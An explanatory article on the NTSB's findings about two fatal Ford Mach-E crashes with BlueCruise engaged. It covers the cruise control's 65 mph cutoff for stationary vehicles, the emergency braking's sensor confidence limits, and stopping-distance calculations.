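Ford designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling faster than 65 mph (105 km/h). A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never detected it moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake road signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped cars, and Ford told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid sudden braking for such objects. The owner's manual doesn't mention the 65 mph cutoff.

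The emergency brake has no such cut-off. According to the manual, it can respond to stationary vehicles at any speed from 3 mph up to the car's maximum. But it needs high confidence from the radar and camera together, and Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems of this type to reach that level when approaching a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. The cruise control and the emergency brake shared their sensors and had a similar weakness, which would make any backup built this way prone to common-cause failure.

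The Philadelphia car recorded two seconds of sensor data. At 2.0 and 1.8 s before impact, the system was tracking a moving vehicle, probably a car that had just swerved around the stationary cars. The system first detected the car it was about to hit only 0.4 s before impact, from 15 m away. The NTSB thinks this detection came from the radar alone, since the camera had registered no threat. The system's confidence stayed too low to trigger braking, and the system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 s.

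In San Antonio, the module that should have stored this information saved nothing, possibly because the crash cut its power. Other records show that emergency braking was switched on and that the car never requested braking, but they don't show whether the sensors detected the stationary Honda.

### Whether the Fords could have stopped

With a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.4 s, the San Antonio car needed about 83 m to stop, or 2.5 s of warning. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for about 400 m. An emergency braking system that detected the Honda from about 100 m away could have prevented the crash, so the limiting factor was sensing rather than braking performance.

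The Philadelphia crash was harder to avoid. The car needed about 76 m to stop. If the system had detected the stationary car 2.0 s before impact, when it was 64 m away, the moving car would still have hit it at about 50 km/h under full braking. At the actual detection distance of 15 m, the brakes would have begun to slow the car only about 2 m before impact. A lower confidence threshold would have made almost no difference unless the sensors had also detected the stationary car much earlier. The swerving vehicle may have hidden it, but the NTSB couldn't establish when that vehicle changed lanes.

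The NTSB concluded that the warning and brake would have been more likely to help if the Ford had kept to the speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h), from which it could have stopped in 33 m. This conclusion is reasonable, but it is based on the car's performance in standard tests, and late detection could have removed much of the benefit. If the sensors had still detected the obstacle only 15 m ahead, the impact speed would have been about 62 km/h.

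The Mach-E had performed well in US and Euro NCAP tests of automatic braking, but none were run at speeds close to those of the crashes. The US tests against a stopped vehicle went up to 25 mph (40 km/h), and Euro NCAP's went up to 50 mph (80 km/h).

Braking too late to avoid a collision can still save lives. In an NTSB example, a car travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) begins emergency braking 146 feet (45 m) from a stationary vehicle. The impact speed falls to 39 mph (63 km/h), and the risk of serious or fatal injury falls from about 76% to less than 1%, according to a study the NTSB cites. The example assumes that braking reaches 1 g in 0.2 s. With 8 m/s² and a 0.4 s delay, the impact speed would be about 88 km/h, so the benefit depends heavily on how quickly and how hard the car brakes. The new US standard requires emergency braking to operate at such speeds, but it doesn't specify how much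 speed the car must lose.

The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and for letting the car's speed-limit function exceed the posted limit by up to 20 mph. It recommended that Ford require emergency braking to stay enabled and restrict speeding. Shepardson reports that Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", and that NHTSA had three investigations into BlueCruise pending. CBT News reports that the board believed even an updated version of BlueCruise would not have prevented these crashes.

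Keeping automatic emergency braking enabled would remove one risk, but it was already enabled in both crashes. To stop in time from these speeds, the cars would have needed to identify a stationary vehicle in the dark from about 80 m away, with enough certainty to brake hard.
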